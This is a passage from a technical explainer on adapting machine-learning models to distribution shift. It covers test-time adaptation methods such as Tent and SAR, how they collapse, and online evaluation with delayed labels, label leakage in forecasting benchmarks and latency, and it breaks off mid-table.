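One of their examples shows why finding the latest facts isn't enough. The records list Elon Musk as the world's richest person from June 8, 2024, and Larry Ellison from September 10, 2025. For a question about August 20, 2025, the correct record is dated 438 days earlier and the wrong one 21 days later, so a search that ranks records by how close their dates are will put Ellison first.

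The paper's own method, Chronos, scores records partly by closeness in time, so it has the same weakness at this step. It then arranges the records it finds on a timeline and links those about the same person or organisation, so the model can identify who held the title on the date in question. This needs no further training, but the records must be correctly dated and the search must return both of them.

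## Updating a model without labels

When labels come too late for retraining, an operator can try *test-time adaptation*, which updates a deployed model from the stream of inputs it is predicting on, usually without labels. The two most closely studied procedures adjust only a network's normalisation layers, and most tests of them use image classifiers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that adjust prompts, small add-on modules or whole networks.

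### Replacing the batch statistics

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each signal that passes through it. Normally it works with statistics from the training data:

1. During training, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β.
2. The layer also stores running averages of these means and variances, and uses the stored values after deployment.
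3. To adapt the network, the operator makes each layer use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of new inputs instead. No weights change.

If a new camera halves the brightness of every image, the first layer's signals halve, and so do their mean and standard deviation. The normalised values stay the same, so the rest of the network is unaffected.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, state the assumption behind this. The correction is exact if the shift changes every signal in a channel in the same way:

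new signal = a × old signal + b

with the same a and b for every image and every position in the image.

### Making predictions more confident

Tent, a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also trains the network on its own predictions. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction has one of 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

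1. Replace the stored statistics with those of the batch, and make predictions.
2. Average the entropy of these predictions.
3. Calculate how a small change in each γ and β would affect the average, and move them one step in the direction that lowers it. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.
4. Keep the new values for the next batch.

Tent assumes that the model's confident predictions are mostly right, and that making an uncertain prediction more confident usually moves it towards the true class. The first assumption held on artificially corrupted photographs, where predictions with lower entropy, meaning more confident ones, were wrong less often.

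The early results were strong. The table gives error rates on two sets of photographs corrupted at the highest severity, and on handwritten digits (MNIST) for a model trained on house numbers (SVHN). In these tests, the model updated itself on the test images before classifying them, which is easier than predicting on a live stream.

| Test | Frozen | New batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
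| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when it adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to house numbers. The model misclassified most of these images before adaptation, so its predictions were a poor guide for training.

### Why neither procedure can follow concept drift

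Both procedures calculate their updates from the inputs and the model's own outputs. When the reader of property news changes her mind, the inputs and outputs stay the same, so the updates do too. Tent would make the filter more confident in predictions that are now mostly wrong.

A label-free update can follow a change in P(Y|X) only if an outside assumption links that change to the inputs, as in label shift. Burns and Steinhardt cite proofs that unlabelled data may not be enough even when P(Y|X) stays the same and the old and new inputs have nearly the same distribution.

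### When recentring backfires

Suppose a classifier sorts cases by a single number. Negatives centre on −1 and positives on +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0, so the classifier gets 2.3% of each class wrong. The classes are equally common in training, so the overall mean is 0.

Now suppose 90% of the cases in a large batch are positive. The batch mean is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and recentring subtracts this from every case. The positives now centre on 0.2, and about 34% of them fall below the threshold. The total error rises from 2.3% to 31%, although neither class has changed. Adjusting the standard deviation as well would not change the error, because rescaling the values around 0 does not move any of them across the threshold at 0.

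Tent's second step would help at first, because most positives are still slightly above the threshold and making predictions more confident pushes the group up. But the learned offset remains after the imbalance ends. If Tent has learned to add back the 0.8 and the next batch is balanced, the negatives centre on −0.2, and the model misclassifies 34% of them.

Burns and Steinhardt give a similar example, then show the effect on corrupted photographs. When all the test images came from one class, replacing the normalisation statistics cut accuracy to below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which all classes share, while late layers respond to features of particular classes and are more sensitive to the class mix.

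Replacing the statistics can also do harm when the class mix and P(Y|X) stay the same. The table shows accuracy in several of their tests.

| Test | Frozen | New batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted photographs) | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with a black border | 65.0% | 52.5% |
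| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 94.8% | 92.8% |

The black border changes the average of the whole image, so the layer also adjusts the centre, which has not changed. Accuracy fell on unchanged photographs because the model was trained on randomly cropped images with black padding, which the test images lacked. When Burns and Steinhardt calculated the new statistics from test images cropped in the same way, accuracy returned to 94.8%. They conclude that the procedure mainly helps with changes in texture and style, and that an operator may find it hard to tell whether the procedure's assumption holds.

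*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports a similar result for mild shifts. It compares methods on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five severities, using shuffled batches of 200 images. New normalization statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3, so most of Tent's gain came from the statistics. On the hardest corruption, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

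But new statistics lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions, and Tent did so in six. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. With the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points with new statistics and 1.1 with Tent.

### Small batches, mixed shifts and unbalanced labels

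Most early tests fed the model large, shuffled batches with a single kind of corruption. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on three harder streams of the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs. It compares batch normalisation with group and layer normalisation, which calculate their statistics within each image and so don't depend on the rest of the batch. The table gives average accuracy.

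| | Batch norm | Group norm | Layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent, images sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| Tent, 15 corruptions mixed | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| Tent, one image at a time | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |

Tent ruined the model with batch normalisation in all three settings. Sorting by class produces the extreme label shift of the worked example, and no single mean suits 15 different corruptions. Small batches give unreliable statistics. If a signal has one value per image, the standard error of its mean is 7% of the signal's standard deviation with 200 independent images and 71% with two. Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, found that accuracy held up with batches of 32 or more but dropped sharply with smaller ones, to 5.5% with two images and 0.14% with one.

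The model with layer normalisation was a transformer and the other two were convolutional networks, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the normalisation layers. The transformer's good averages also include failures. When the images were sorted by class, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy in fog from 47.4% to 69.3% but cut its accuracy in snow from 15.8% to 7.7%.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues reran these settings with group and layer normalisation in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026). With group normalisation, Tent stayed within about a percentage point of the frozen model's 31.4% in every setting, so the large losses reported in 2023 evidently depend on details of the set-up. Mixed corruptions still did harm with layer normalisation, as this table of the transformer's accuracy shows. SAR, ROID and DSBR are later methods that add safeguards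 to entropy minimisation.

| Method | Standard stream | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| ROID | 64.6% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
| DSBR | 64.9% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% |

The best current methods do far better than Tent, but which one to use depends on how the data arrive. ROID was by far the best when images arrived in class order, but it was no more accurate than random guessing among 1,000 classes when they arrived one at a time.

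### Collapse to a few classes

In the worst failures, the model predicts the same class for every input. This fully minimizes Tent's objective, the entropy of the model's predictions, because assigning 100% probability to one class gives zero entropy.

In the earlier example, the classes centred on −1 and +1 are now equally common, and a shift lowers every case by 1.2. The network doesn't recentre its inputs, and the entropy step can change only a shared offset. The positives now centre on −0.2, so 66% of them are below the threshold. Making predictions more confident pushes the positives further down, until the model calls everything negative. With a shift of 0.8, the positives would centre on 0.2, and the same procedure would push them back up. The outcome depends on whether more than half of the positives have crossed the threshold.

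Nielen and colleagues found this pattern in tissue images. They trained a model at one hospital and adapted it to others, where about half of the images showed tumours. At one new hospital, the frozen model classified 63% of images as normal, and entropy minimisation reduced this to 52%. At another, the frozen model misclassified more than half of the tumour images and classified 85% of all images as normal. After adaptation, it classified every image as normal. In a test with heavy fog added to ImageNet photographs, the frozen model labelled 25.5% of the images as geysers, and the adapted model labelled 99.3% as geysers.

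Average accuracy can hide severe failures. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the average accuracy of a convolutional network from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though it lowered accuracy to chance level on a substantial share of the pairs.

*CAMA* (2026) proves a simple bound for the final stage. If every case in a batch already has the same most likely class, then

average probability of that class ≥ exp(−average entropy)

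When the average entropy falls to 0.1, the predicted class has an average probability of at least 90%. An operator who tracks only the model's confidence would mistake a collapse for an improvement. Confidence can also rise without any change in the predicted classes. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a network can lower its entropy just by enlarging the raw scores from which it calculates its probabilities.

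Nielen and colleagues designed DSBR to prevent collapse by giving each predicted class equal influence on the update. At the hospital where the model classified 85% of images as normal, each of those images gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and each image classified as a tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. DSBR raised average accuracy on the tissue images to 96.5%, with no collapse at any pair of hospitals.

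These tests suited the method because the two classes were about equally common. At a hospital where only 15% of images show tumours, a perfect model would also produce an 85/15 split, and there would be no bias to correct. Someone who has only the predictions, without labels, can't tell the two hospitals apart. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced labels can weaken the method.

### Filtering out unreliable cases

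Many methods update only on cases with low entropy. SAR, from Niu and colleagues' 2023 study, has three safeguards:

- It ignores cases whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, because these tend to produce large, erratic updates.
- It looks for parameter values around which small changes barely affect the entropy, so that a bad update does less damage.
- It restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy falls close to zero, which is a sign of collapse.

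With images sorted by class, the transformer's accuracy was 47.6% without safeguards, 53.1% with the filter alone, 54.5% with the filter and the second safeguard, and 58.2% with parameter restoration as well. For the network with group normalisation, the filter and the second safeguard together raised accuracy from 24.6% to 37.0%, and restoring the parameters did not raise it further.

A filter can't remove confident mistakes. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that on the PACS image collection, 28% of test images passed such a filter but only 15% were correctly predicted. Even if both figures are shares of the whole test set, the model trained on wrong labels for nearly half of the selected images.

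A filter can also be so strict that it effectively stops adaptation. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a version of EATA, a method that skips both uncertain and repetitive cases, and its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points. This is probably because the filter skipped any case whose prediction had a similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to that average, so the filter would skip nearly every case.

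### Long runs and resets

Small errors can build up because each update starts from a model that earlier updates have changed. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches of changing corruptions, and Tent did slightly better when a corruption returned. But that run was short, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, report a case in which accuracy fell dramatically only after about 60,000 steps.

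They attribute the decline to a loss of plasticity, since models that they periodically reset to their original weights adapted better later on. However, they measure plasticity by accuracy. A model that can still learn but has learned from too many wrong predictions would also lose accuracy and improve after a reset. The evidence for a loss of plasticity in the stricter sense used earlier is therefore weak.

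A full reset removes the accumulated errors along with everything useful the model has learned, so accuracy drops until it has adapted again. Resets at random times did no better in the long run than no resets. Wang, Li and colleagues instead watch for "label flips", images whose predicted class changes from one update to the next. Flips usually become rarer as the model settles. When they rise well above their lowest level, the method mixes the current weights with the original ones:

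new weights = λ × current weights + γ × original weights

where γ is a mixing weight, not the scale in a normalisation layer, and λ + γ is less than 1 to keep the weights from growing over time. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, also argue against full resets on a fixed schedule, because the schedule ignores the actual risk of collapse. Their method chooses both when to reset and which parts of the network to reset.

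### Falling back to a safer model

An operator can also stop the updates while the model seems unreliable. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for forecasts of whether prices will rise or fall the next day. When average uncertainty is high, the system refreshes only the batch statistics and skips the entropy step.

On QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index, the frozen model was right on 50.3% of days from 2020 to 2025, compared with 52.5% for new statistics alone and 46.3% for entropy updates. The order was reversed on SPY, which tracks the S&P 500, with entropy updates at 51.2%, the frozen model at 50.4% and new statistics at 49.8%. Each figure has a standard error of around 1.3 points, because there were at most about 1,500 trading days, so only the drop from entropy updates on QQQ stands out. In the paper's significance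 tests, new statistics come out ahead in all three markets, but the sign of the result for the euro–dollar exchange rate contradicts the paper's own convention.

Refreshing the statistics is a risky fallback when the class mix has changed, as the worked example shows. A frozen copy of the original model is safer because its behaviour doesn't depend on recent inputs. Keeping this copy takes little extra memory if the updates change only the normalisation layers, but running both models on every case roughly doubles the computation needed for prediction.

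### How fast a model can recover without labels

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse how quickly label-free updates adapt a model when a single shift is followed by a stable period. The *recovery complexity* τ(ε, δ) is the first step from which the chance of an excess error above ε stays at or below δ. Excess error is measured against the model that does best on the label-free objective among those close to the original.

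The main assumption is that this objective, such as low entropy, points in roughly the right direction. If ∇ψ is the gradient of the label-free loss and ∇ℓ that of the true loss, then

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

where α > 0 measures how well the two agree and ζ ≥ 0 allows for a systematic error. For a simple gradient method, recovery then takes at most a constant times

C / (B × α² × ε) × log((Δ + ε) / ε)

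steps. B is the batch size, Δ limits the size of the shift, and C is at least 1 and grows as neighbouring inputs become more alike. When ζ = 0, no method that learns from the same noisy gradients can improve on this by more than a constant and the logarithm.

Recovery time depends most on the agreement α. Halving α quadruples the recovery time, while a larger shift increases it only logarithmically. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps but leaves the total number of inputs unchanged, since each step uses twice as many. When neighbouring inputs are similar, as successive video frames are, each batch is less informative. If C is 5, a batch of 200 is only as informative as 40 independent inputs.

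The guarantee also requires the systematic error to be small:

ζ / (αμ) ≤ εδ / 2

where μ measures how sharply the losses curve. If the left side is 0.001 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure, the result covers only excess errors of at least 0.04. Zhou and colleagues say that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when the condition fails, but the theorem itself shows only that the condition is enough for their simple method.

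With several shifts, recovery periods add up. For K abrupt shifts in T steps, the share of steps with too much error is at most

δ + (K + 1) × τ / T

With nine shifts in 10,000 steps, a recovery time of 100 steps and δ = 5%, the bound is 15%. If shifts come every 100 steps, the model never has time to recover and the bound guarantees nothing. Gradual drift adds an error that depends on how finely one divides the drift into steps.

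The theory assumes that the label-free loss is bowl-shaped near the original model, but entropy often isn't. With two classes, entropy peaks at a 50/50 prediction and falls on both sides, so minimizing it can push a model towards either class. More importantly, nobody can check α without labels. When the news reader changes her mind, ∇ψ doesn't change, but ∇ℓ for the affected articles roughly reverses direction.

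Zhou and colleagues ran experiments with labels available for checking. They found positive agreement on three sets of corrupted photographs, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each set. When neighbouring images were strongly related, the agreement turned negative and Tent collapsed.

### Conditions for switching it on

Before turning on label-free updates, an operator should be able to confirm the following:

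- The change affects how the inputs look and not what they mean. A new scanner qualifies, but a new type of fraud doesn't. This has to come from knowledge of the cause or from labels.
- The frozen model has lost enough accuracy to leave room for improvement, but is still right about most cases in every class. If its predicted class shares are far from what the operator expects, entropy minimisation may make them worse.
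- With batch normalisation, each batch contains at least a few dozen independent cases from one source, in about the same class mix as the training data. Otherwise, a model with group or layer normalisation is safer, though not immune to collapse.
- The method has beaten the frozen model on labelled data from past shifts, replayed in their original order and for as long as the operator plans to run it without a reset.
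- A frozen copy is ready to take over, and the operator has decided in advance what will trigger the switch. Confidence is a bad trigger. Predicted class shares are better, and a small supply of new labels is better still.

The labels are most useful on cases where the frozen and updated models disagree. Suppose there are two classes and the operator labels 50 randomly chosen disagreements. If the frozen model is right on 35 of them, the updates have almost certainly reduced accuracy, because two equally accurate models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

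## Testing an adaptive predictor online

To find out whether an adaptive predictor is worth running for a year, through quiet months as well as sudden changes, an operator can replay past data in time order and let the predictor learn only from labels it would have had by then. A sample of labelled disagreements shows only which of two models is better at one moment.

### Predict, score, wait, update

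Researchers call this online evaluation, or sometimes *prequential* evaluation. If labels arrive d steps late, each example goes through three steps:

1. At time t, the model receives the input x_t and makes a prediction, which the operator stores.
2. At time t + d, the label y_t arrives. The operator scores the stored prediction as a_t = 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. The model may now learn from x_t and y_t.

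The operator tests the model on each example before training on it, so no data has to be set aside. If the label for an example seen at time t arrives at time t + d, scoring a fresh prediction at t + d would overstate the accuracy, because by then the model has learned from labels that had not arrived at time t.

The usual summary is the running accuracy, the share of predictions so far that were right:

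A_t = [(t − 1) × A_{t−1} + a_t] / t

Running accuracy, the average over all examples so far, changes slowly once there are many examples. A model that was 85% accurate on 500 examples and 45% accurate on the next 100 still has a running accuracy of 78%. An average over only recent examples reacts sooner, but it understates short drops and shows recovery late. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for 20 examples and then recovers, a 50-example average falls only to 74% and does not return to 90% until 70 examples after the drop began.

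### Drop, recovery time and regret

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines several measures for programs that learn from rewards. Two of them also apply to predictors. The accuracy drop after a change measures robustness, and recovery time measures adaptation speed.

Wibowo and colleagues measure the drop in performance by comparing the last observation before the change with the first one after it. For a classifier, this would compare only two predictions, so an average is better. If labels arrive d steps late, the model makes its first d predictions after the change without having seen any new labels. The operator can therefore compare the average accuracy of those d predictions with the accuracy before the change.

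Wibowo and colleagues measure recovery time from the change until performance first reaches a stated target after its lowest point. They assign the full length of the test window to any run that never reaches the target, which makes averages hard to interpret. If three runs recover in 100 steps and a fourth never does, the average is 200 steps with a 500-step window and 575 with a 2,000-step window. Reporting the share of unrecovered runs separately is safer. If the new data are harder to predict, the accuracy of a model trained on them is a fairer target than the old accuracy, as with the transfer ratio.

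Regret counts the extra mistakes a model makes compared with a reference that someone picks in hindsight:

regret = mistakes of the model − mistakes of the reference

One common reference is the best fixed predictor, the single rule that would have made the fewest mistakes on the whole stream. Another is the best changing predictor, a sequence of rules that may switch at most a set number of times. Without that limit, the sequence could use a different rule for every example and never be wrong. An adaptive model can have negative regret against the best fixed predictor, but it must find each new rule quickly to have low regret against the best changing one.

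Each of these figures applies to a particular model and a particular change. Wibowo and colleagues trained programs to reach a goal on a grid, then made the obstacles move partway through. The DQN learning algorithm returned close to its earlier success rate, while PPO recovered little. When the sensors shifted instead, DQN's performance dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly. The researchers also combine their adaptation measures into one score, but the formula reduces the penalty for slow recovery when performance has climbed far from its lowest point. A deeper fall can therefore reduce that penalty, which is a good reason to keep the measures separate.

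### Equal averages, opposite profiles

Suppose the relation between inputs and labels changes after the 500th of 1,000 examples. A robust model stays fixed throughout, while a fast-adapting model keeps updating.

| Examples | Robust model | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 82% | 85% |
| 501–600 | 78% | 45% |
| 601–700 | 78% | 75% |
| 701–1,000 | 78% | 85% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

Both models make 200 mistakes. The robust model's accuracy drops by 4 points and never returns to 80%, while the fast learner's drops by 40 points but is back above 80% after about 200 examples.

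Regret over the whole stream doesn't distinguish the robust model from the fast learner either. If the best rule for each half is 90% accurate there and 40% accurate in the other half, and no fixed rule beats the robust model's 80%, then both models have a regret of 0 against the best fixed predictor and 100 mistakes against the best changing one. Their regret differs only over shorter periods. In the 100 examples after the change, the robust model makes 12 more mistakes than the best changing predictor, and the fast learner makes 45 more. In the last 300 examples, the robust model makes 36 more and the fast learner makes 15 more.

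As in the earlier break-even example, the better choice depends on how often changes come and how late labels arrive. If the relation switches back and forth every 1,000 examples, both models still average 80%. But a label delay of 100 examples would keep the fast learner at 45% for another 100 examples after each change, lowering its average to 76%, while the frozen model would stay at 80%. A test that ignored the delay would wrongly show the two models as equal.

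### When neighbouring labels match

High online accuracy can also come from a pattern that has little to do with adaptation, such as consecutive examples sharing a label. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, replayed 460,000 photographs of landmarks in time order. A "blind" classifier that repeated the last label without using the photographs was right 50% of the time, presumably because people upload several pictures of a place at once. Random guessing among the 10,788 landmarks would be right about 0.01% of the time. On 39 million Flickr photographs sorted into just over 700 places, a blind classifier that chose the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time.

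Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which keeps a pretrained network's features fixed and trains only the last layer, always on the newest images. The table compares it with two other ways of training on the landmark stream.

| Training | Online accuracy | Accuracy on past data |
|---|---|---|
| Newest images, last layer only (OverAdapt) | 82% | 5% |
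| Newest images, whole network | 78% | 7% |
| Random images from the whole past, whole network | 34% | 42% |

OverAdapt scored more than 30 points higher in online accuracy than the best published method in the comparison, but had forgotten almost everything it had learned.

The proposed remedy, near-future accuracy, skips S examples before scoring. A model that has learned from everything up to example t has to predict example t + 1 + S:

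a_t = 1 if the model at time t is right about example t + 1 + S, and 0 otherwise

Hammoud and colleagues choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, to keep the test examples close in time to the latest training examples. This S was 256 examples for the landmarks and 16,384 for the Flickr photographs. Under the new measure, models trained on the newest images lost about 70% of their accuracy on landmarks. Models trained on random past images kept about the same accuracy and scored much higher than those trained on the newest images.

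Near-future accuracy is equivalent to adding a label delay of S examples, which makes it less suitable for measuring recovery. After a sudden change in the Flickr stream, the next 16,384 scored predictions would all come from models that had seen no example from after the change, however fast they learn. If the real label delay is already longer than S, testing with that delay is enough to stop models from scoring well by repeating recent labels, and no extra gap is needed. If labels do arrive before the next prediction, repeating the last label is a legitimate rule, but its accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned a new relation between images and labels.

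Hammoud and colleagues conclude that models which retain and reuse old data also adapt better, and they doubt that retaining old data and adapting inherently conflict. With about ten updates per batch of landmark photographs, the best method reached 38% accuracy on near-future data and kept 77% on past data. But these streams mainly change which places appear and how the photographs look. Each landmark keeps its name, so old examples stay correct, whereas concept drift would make them wrong.

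### Labels used before they exist

A 24-step forecast made at step 100 covers steps 101 to 124, so the true values aren't all known until step 124. Many tests of online forecasting have nevertheless let the model train on all 24 values at step 101, just before it forecasts steps 102 to 125. The model has then already been trained on 23 of the 24 values it is about to predict.

Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this matters. They updated three forecasters after every step, once with labels that leaked early and once with the latest labels that would really have been available. Across five datasets, the squared error was on average 107% higher with the available labels. The order of the models could change too, as these errors for 24-step forecasts on ETTm1 show. (ETTm1 holds readings from an electricity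 transformer every 15 minutes, and ETTh2 holds hourly ones.)

| Forecaster | Leaked labels | Available labels |
|---|---|---|
| OneNet | 0.173 | 1.335 |
| PatchTST | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| FSNet | 0.584 | 0.763 |

OneNet moved from first place to last. Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as evidence of drift between the latest complete example and the current forecast. Drift may explain some of the gap, but a leaked label reveals most of the next answer, so the gap would be large even in a series that never drifted.

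Their own method, Proceed, tries to compensate for the delay:

1. Fine-tune the forecaster on the latest example with a complete answer, which is H steps old for an H-step forecast.
2. Summarise that example and the current input as two lists of numbers, and subtract one from the other to estimate how the data have changed.
3. Feed the difference to a small network that rescales the forecaster's weights.
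4. Make the forecast, then undo the rescaling before the next step.

The small network learns in advance, from pairs of past examples in shuffled order, which rescaling suits which change. With PatchTST and 24-step forecasts on ETTh2, the error was 2.880 for the frozen model, 2.092 with plain fine-tuning and 1.735 with Proceed. On weather data, the three errors were 0.746, 0.735 and 0.724, so there was little to gain. Zhao and Shen report that Proceed reduced error by an average of 21.9% compared with frozen models, but this average includes an older network that failed badly when frozen. On 48-step weather forecasts, Proceed cut that network's error from 9.718 to 0.959 and PatchTST's only from 1.006 to 0.973. Proceed estimates the current change from inputs, so it cannot anticipate concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

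### An audit with realistic delays

In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) varied the delay, d, before a model could learn from the true values. If it made a forecast at step s, it could learn from the true values for that forecast only from step s + d. For 24-step forecasts, d = 24 is the shortest delay that avoids using future values. They also tried 48 and 96, since meters and data checks often add further delay. They tested four published methods, TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA, each of which adjusts the inputs or outputs of a frozen PatchTST forecaster. These are classed as test-time adaptation methods, but unlike the label-free methods described earlier, they learn from true values.

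Simple adapters looked far better than they were when they received labels too early. One such adapter adds a running average of recent errors to each forecast. On ETTh2, its squared error was 0.63 with leaked labels and 1.32 with the shortest delay that prevented leakage, a rise of 110%. The paper describes this as gains inflated by up to 110%, but the percentage is the increase in error. Repeating the last observed value gave an error of 1.12, so the adapter beat this naive forecast only with leaked labels.

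This table gives the squared errors at the shortest honest delay. The last two rows show simple linear correctors that the team ran for comparison.

| | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.043 | 71.8 | 2.574 |
| Repeat yesterday's value | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.768 | 6.46 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.655 | 4.76 | 0.413 |
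| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.656 | 4.81 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.648 | 5.52 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.787 | 6.62 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.62 | 1.49 | 0.697 | 5.46 | not run |
| Filter bank | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.624 | 4.76 | 0.410 |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

On ETTm1 the published methods did adapt. DynaTTA cut the frozen model's error by 60%, COSA by 33% and TAFAS by 8%. PETSA cut it by 1.5%, but that gain was significant for only one of three trained copies of the forecaster. The frozen model was unusually weak on this dataset and did worse than repeating yesterday's value. At this delay, repeating yesterday's value also beat every published method except DynaTTA.

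On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain over the frozen model was 0.5%, by TAFAS on Traffic, and it became a loss at longer delays. On each of the four, at least one published method was significantly worse than the frozen model. PETSA's error was higher than the frozen model's by 11% on Traffic, 20% on Weather and 39% on Electricity, where all four methods increased the error. On ETTh2 with a delay of 96 steps, COSA's error reached 2.13.

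Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *The Forecast After the Forecast* that adapters of this kind rely on future labels to varying degrees. The audit doesn't support this claim for the code it tested. At the shortest delay that uses no future labels, Fentazi and colleagues' timing changes did not alter how the four released methods behaved, so removing a leak cannot explain the weak results.

An online test can let a method learn from some of a forecast's true values before the rest arrive, without leaking future data. At step 110, the true values for the first ten steps of the forecast made at step 100 are already known, and all four methods may learn from them. These partial updates seem to have hurt COSA on ETTm1, where its error fell from 1.02 to 0.90 when a longer delay turned them off.

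### The filter bank

The audit's own corrector is much simpler than the methods it tested. For each series and each of the 24 future steps, a filter forms a weighted sum w·x of four inputs: the frozen model's forecast, a constant, and the latest value and yesterday's value, both measured from the mean of the last day. It starts with all its weight on the frozen forecast. When a true value y becomes available, recursive least squares, a standard method from signal processing, updates the weights:

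g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g × (y − w·x)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

P is a table of how uncertain each weight still is. More uncertain weights move further, so nobody has to choose a learning rate. A forgetting factor λ below 1 keeps P from shrinking to zero, which would stop the learning. The bank runs six such filters, with values of λ from 0.99 to 1, and outputs the median of seven forecasts: the filters' six and the frozen model's.

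Choosing whichever filter did best recently works badly when labels arrive late, because a filter that starts to fail stays in use for up to d more steps, until its errors become known. With the team's own linear forecaster, selection gave an error of 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on Weather, compared with 1.17 and 0.80 for the median. Selection beat the median only on Electricity, by about 10%, because the filter with the shortest memory was best throughout.

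The median needs no feedback and is robust to a minority of wild forecasts. On Electricity, some filters had errors in the thousands, and the bank was barely affected. But when most of the forecasts are slightly wrong, the median is too. The bank has six adapting filters and one frozen forecast, so the frozen model is always in the minority, and on ETTh2 the bank was significantly worse than the frozen model at delays of 48 and 96 steps. The ELF-style corrector, which Fentazi and colleagues rebuilt from another team's design, avoids this problem. It fits a linear forecast to the last 96 readings and weights it against the frozen forecast according to their recent errors, so weight shifts back to the frozen model when the linear forecasts get worse.

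Slower learning also worked better as the label delay grew. The best learning rate for gradient methods fell, and the best forgetting factor rose. An operator who tunes a model with leaked labels will therefore tend to make it learn too fast.

The audit team tested all four methods on a single type of forecaster, used one trained copy of it on three of the datasets, and did not tune the methods for each dataset. It also used an unusual split, with 25% of each series for training and 70% for the online test, so the errors are not comparable with those in other papers. The results are strong evidence against assuming that these adapters help by default, but they don't show that gradient-based adaptation can't work.

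### Updates that take too long

Most tests also pause the stream while the model updates. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, removed this pause for nine label-free methods on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. In one of their three protocols, a new batch of 64 images arrives at fixed intervals, and the model misses any batch that comes and goes while it is busy. Accuracy over the whole stream is then

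share of batches served × accuracy on those batches

A method that serves half the batches must be twice as accurate on them as the frozen model to match its overall accuracy. The table shows the results when a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, which is barely longer than the frozen model needs to process one.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches served | Accuracy on those | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
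| Frozen | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New batch statistics | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
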